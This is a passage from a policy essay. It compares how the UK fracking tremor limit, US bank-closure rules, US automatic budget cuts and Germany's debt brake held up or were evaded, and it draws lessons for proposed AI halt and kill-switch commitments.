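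More than four fifths of 252 failed banks that GAO examined had been on a regulators' watch list, typically for 631 days. The law let regulators act on such early signs but didn't require it, and in many cases they took no formal action or waited until the last few days. Regulators told GAO that the mandatory steps helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to give the banks more time. This is fairly good evidence that a law should require action instead of only allowing it, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require it.

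GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. The regulators generally agreed, while bankers cited the report to support their complaint that regulators focused too much on capital, according to American Banker. Regulators had not added such a trigger when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised by the official measure until it failed. It had about $16 billion of equity, but rising interest rates had left it with roughly $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and the rules didn't count those losses. When customers learned that the bank needed money, they withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, which was far too fast for a 90-day timetable to be of any use. Signature Bank failed the same weekend and First Republic in May,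 also without first falling below the capital thresholds. The FDIC initially estimated that the three failures cost it about $35 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive urged Congress to exempt mid-sized banks like his from stricter supervision, and in 2018 Congress loosened the requirements for many of them without changing the closure rule. An AI company could likewise leave a trigger in place and lobby over how officials measure whether it has been met, which would attract much less attention than lobbying to remove it.

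The rule also worked differently for the largest banks. In 2008 the government rescued several of them because it feared that their failure would spread. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive money or extra time. When a small bank closes, the FDIC usually sells it to a healthy one, often over a weekend, and its customers keep using their accounts. The 90 days' notice lets buyers examine the books first, which raises their bids. In effect, regulators can close a small bank because a fallback is already arranged and banks pay for it through the insurance fund.

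### Automatic cuts in the US budget

Congress has also tried to bind itself. In 1985, when the government was borrowing about 5% of national income, it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. The Act set a maximum deficit for each year, starting at $171.9 billion in 1986 and falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and several other programmes were exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), Senator Phil Gramm, one of the Act's sponsors, later said that he had never wanted the cuts to be carried out and had meant them as a threat to force a compromise.

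The threat grew as the targets fell. This table combines the Research Service's figures for 1991 with figures for earlier years from Keith's *Budget Sequesters* (2004).

| Budget year | Cuts required | Share of affected defence spending | Share of other affected spending | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% | They took effect in full |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | 10.5% | 8.5% | A budget deal replaced them after two months |
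| 1990 | $16.1 billion | 4.3% | 5.3% | Congress reduced them to about $4.6 billion |
| 1991 | $83.4 billion | 34.7% | 31.6% | Congress replaced the law |

Congress accepted cuts of under 5% but would not accept cuts of a third. The 1990 cuts are an exception. They were about as deep as those of 1986, but Congress still shrank them, perhaps because lawmakers had learned by then that they could.

They had also learned to avoid the trigger. Because the law tested a forecast made before the budget year began, an optimistic forecast could meet the target on paper. The government sold assets for one-off gains, and it moved a military payday from October 1, 1989 to September 30 so that the wages fell in the previous budget year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Is a Success*. In the three years when cuts were ordered, the actual deficit exceeded the target by about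 $60 billion on average. Senator Ernest Hollings, who co-wrote the law, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Congress was using it as "a shield to hide behind".

At first the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and does not work for the president, determined the size of the cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official who answered to Congress could not dictate the president's actions. A new law in 1987 gave the job to the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's staff and whose forecasts tended to be optimistic. The 1987 law also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993 and raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion.

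Gramm-Rudman-Hollings still had some effect. The Minneapolis Fed found that federal spending had been constrained since the targets came in. Heritage Foundation's *Washington's Budget Binge* attributes much of the deficit's fall, from 6.3% of national output in 1983 to 3.0% in 1989, to the law, although the economy was also growing. In 1990 the law threatened to cut many programmes by a third. Those cuts were too severe to carry out, but the prospect of them pushed President George H. W. Bush and Congress to agree on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. Anthropic's old promise to pause similarly pushed its staff to finish safeguards on time.

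The 1990 agreement also replaced the deficit targets with limits on annual spending and a pay-as-you-go rule, which barred new tax and benefit laws from increasing the deficit overall. This was a better trigger, because a recession or a bad forecast could no longer set it off. For several years Congress mostly complied. Later it began passing special laws to prevent cuts, and in December 2002 it ended the rule by setting the recorded balance to zero.

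Congress passed a similar rule in 2010, and it has never led to a cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws between 2010 and 2025 whose effects Congress wholly or partly left out of the calculation, and five laws that erased the running balance. Together, these laws removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard. Both parties did this, for tax cuts as well as for spending.

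In 2025 new laws, chiefly a large tax law, left a balance of $529 billion for the following year. CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, says in *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* that the cuts would have come to at most $200 billion, because the rule exempts many programmes and limits cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to 4%. In November Congress set the balance to zero in the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown. A budget analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* says lawmakers chose that bill because cancelling the cuts needed 60 votes in the Senate. A supermajority requirement gives little protection if lawmakers can attach the cancellation to a bill that has to pass. A future Congress could cancel an AI halt the same way, for example by adding the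 cancellation to a bill that funds hospitals.

Smaller automatic cuts have lasted. A 2011 law cuts most Medicare payments by 2% and makes other cuts as well. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), which records that the pay-as-you-go balance was wiped, also notes that the government had separately ordered the 2011 law's cuts for 2026.

### Germany's debt brake

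Germany put its borrowing limit in the constitution in 2009. Since 2016 the federal government has been allowed to borrow no more than 0.35% of national output a year, after adjusting for booms and recessions, and from 2020 the states could not take on any new net debt. Changing the limit takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. But in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the government's control, a majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit if they also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt, and a government usually has that majority already.

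Germany's borrowing limit was easy to keep at first. Public debt fell from about 80% of national output in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, helped by steady growth and very low interest rates. The Bundestag then suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic and the energy crisis. Few people objected to borrowing in a pandemic, and the limit's escape clause was meant to allow it.

The government had permission to borrow €60 billion to deal with the pandemic, didn't need it, and moved the unused permission to a climate fund for use in later years. The amount was more than four times what the limit would normally have allowed in a year. Opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, 197 members in all, challenged the move, and in November 2023 the court declared it void (Federal Constitutional Court, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023). The judges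 required a causal link between an emergency and the borrowing it justifies, and applied the limit year by year (Federal Constitutional Court, *Judgment of 15 November 2023*, 2023). The economist Silke Uebelmesser called the ruling very strict and wrote that it surprised many people (*Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget*, 2023).

The judges were the only authority in the four cases to stop a national government from spending money it had already planned to spend. But they could act only because the opposition brought them a case, and the government responded partly by declaring an emergency for 2023 when the year was nearly over. Disagreement over the limit broke up the governing coalition in late 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute.

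The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks their leader, Friedrich Merz, agreed to loosen it, as doubts grew about whether the United States would keep defending Europe. Parties that opposed the plan were about to hold more than a third of the new Bundestag, enough to block it, so the outgoing Bundestag met again to vote on it. Several parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the session and failed (Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025)). The plan needed 489 votes and received 513, with 207 against, according to Courthouse News; Oppenhoff counts 512 in favour. In the upper house it received 53 of 69 votes, seven more than it needed, The Wire reports.

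The amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of national output from the limit, created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects, and let the states borrow up to 0.35% of national output. The limit still applies to ordinary spending. Bruegel's *What does German debt brake reform mean for Europe?* (2025) welcomed the change and expected debt to settle at around 100% of national output.

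The party that had enforced the limit in court led the effort to loosen it sixteen months later, when the party was about to govern. Opponents enforce a limit well as long as they don't expect it to constrain them. Rival AI companies that police one another's pauses may also become lenient once each has a model it wants to release.

### Which features went with survival

| Rule | Who was affected | Who decided | Trigger | Cost when it applied | Result |
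| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracking limit | One active company, with no commercial production | A regulator, with outside monitoring | A measured number | An 18-hour pause | The limit withstood lobbying, and a longer ban followed |
| Bank closures | One bank at a time, usually small | Regulators, with the FDIC's consent for delays | A clear number that moves late | Owners lose their investment, insured customers almost nothing | Regulators applied it hundreds of times, with little effect on losses |
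| US budget cuts | Millions of people and many industries | Congress, which could cancel the cuts | A number that depended on forecasts or on what Congress counted | Up to a third of affected spending | Congress postponed, replaced or waived them |
| German debt brake | The whole federal budget | Parliament, under a court's supervision | A number with an emergency clause | Less spending or higher taxes | Parliament suspended it for four years, then loosened it |

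The fracking limit and the bank rule lasted best, and both imposed small losses on few people when they applied. The same pattern appears within individual cases. Regulators closed hundreds of small banks while the government rescued very large ones, and Congress lets a 2% Medicare cut continue but cancelled a larger one. These comparisons are more informative than those between countries because the institutions were much the same and the main difference was the size of the loss.

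It also helped when the enforcers were independent. The fracking regulator earned nothing from gas, and Germany's judges did not have to balance the budget they struck down. In the United States, the people who broke the budget rules could cancel the penalty themselves. But independent officials can apply only the rule that exists, so the bank regulators' independence helped little when the rule left out losses on bonds.

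All four triggers were numerical, unlike those in most AI commitments, but this clarity mattered less than one might expect. People could not argue about whether they had crossed a clear threshold, so they argued about where to set it or arranged their accounts to avoid crossing it.

Whom the rules restrict may explain the results just as well. The two that lasted restrict companies, while the two that gave way restrict the governments that made them. A shutdown law for AI would resemble the rules that lasted, and a company's own pause policy, such as the one Anthropic rewrote, would resemble those that gave way. A government that runs its own services on AI would be in between, since halting the model would also disrupt its own work.

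How an AI halt would fare depends largely on which of these cases it resembled. Restricting one model for a few days, while customers use an older one, would be closer to a pause at Preston New Road or the sale of a small bank. Switching off every leading model would affect businesses in every constituency, as the budget cuts did. Britain's fracking industry had never sold gas commercially when its limit took effect, whereas Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in nine months.

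### How little four cases can prove

Four cases with overlapping features are not enough to separate these explanations. The fracking limit had a cheap halt, an independent regulator, a weak industry and unhappy neighbours, and any of them could have been decisive. A match between a feature and the outcomes could also be a coincidence. If the fracking and bank rules count as survivors and the two budget rules as failures, a yes-or-no feature assigned to each case by coin toss would match the outcomes perfectly one time in 16. Somebody who examined ten such features would have a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

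These cases are also famous partly because people fought over them, and rules that work without a fight get less attention. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when prices fall 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020 without anyone seriously trying to cancel the halts. Adding that case would strengthen the impression that halts survive when they are short and cause little disruption, but other cases might weaken it.

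A commitment can also survive without achieving much. The bank rule, for example, saved little money. Some of the broken commitments were probably worth breaking. Cutting a third of many federal programmes in 1990 could have done more harm than the deficit, and Germany may have been right to borrow for its defence.

The dangers these rules address also differ from those of AI. Deficits cause harm slowly, so a government that breaks its rule can correct the mistake later, and a small tremor may cause only minor damage, such as cracked plaster. People might defend an AI halt much more firmly if they thought it was preventing an epidemic, or abandon it sooner if the danger never became visible. None of the four rules required a foreign rival to stop as well, so they offer no evidence on whether a country could maintain a halt while fearing that a rival, such as China or the United States, was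 continuing.
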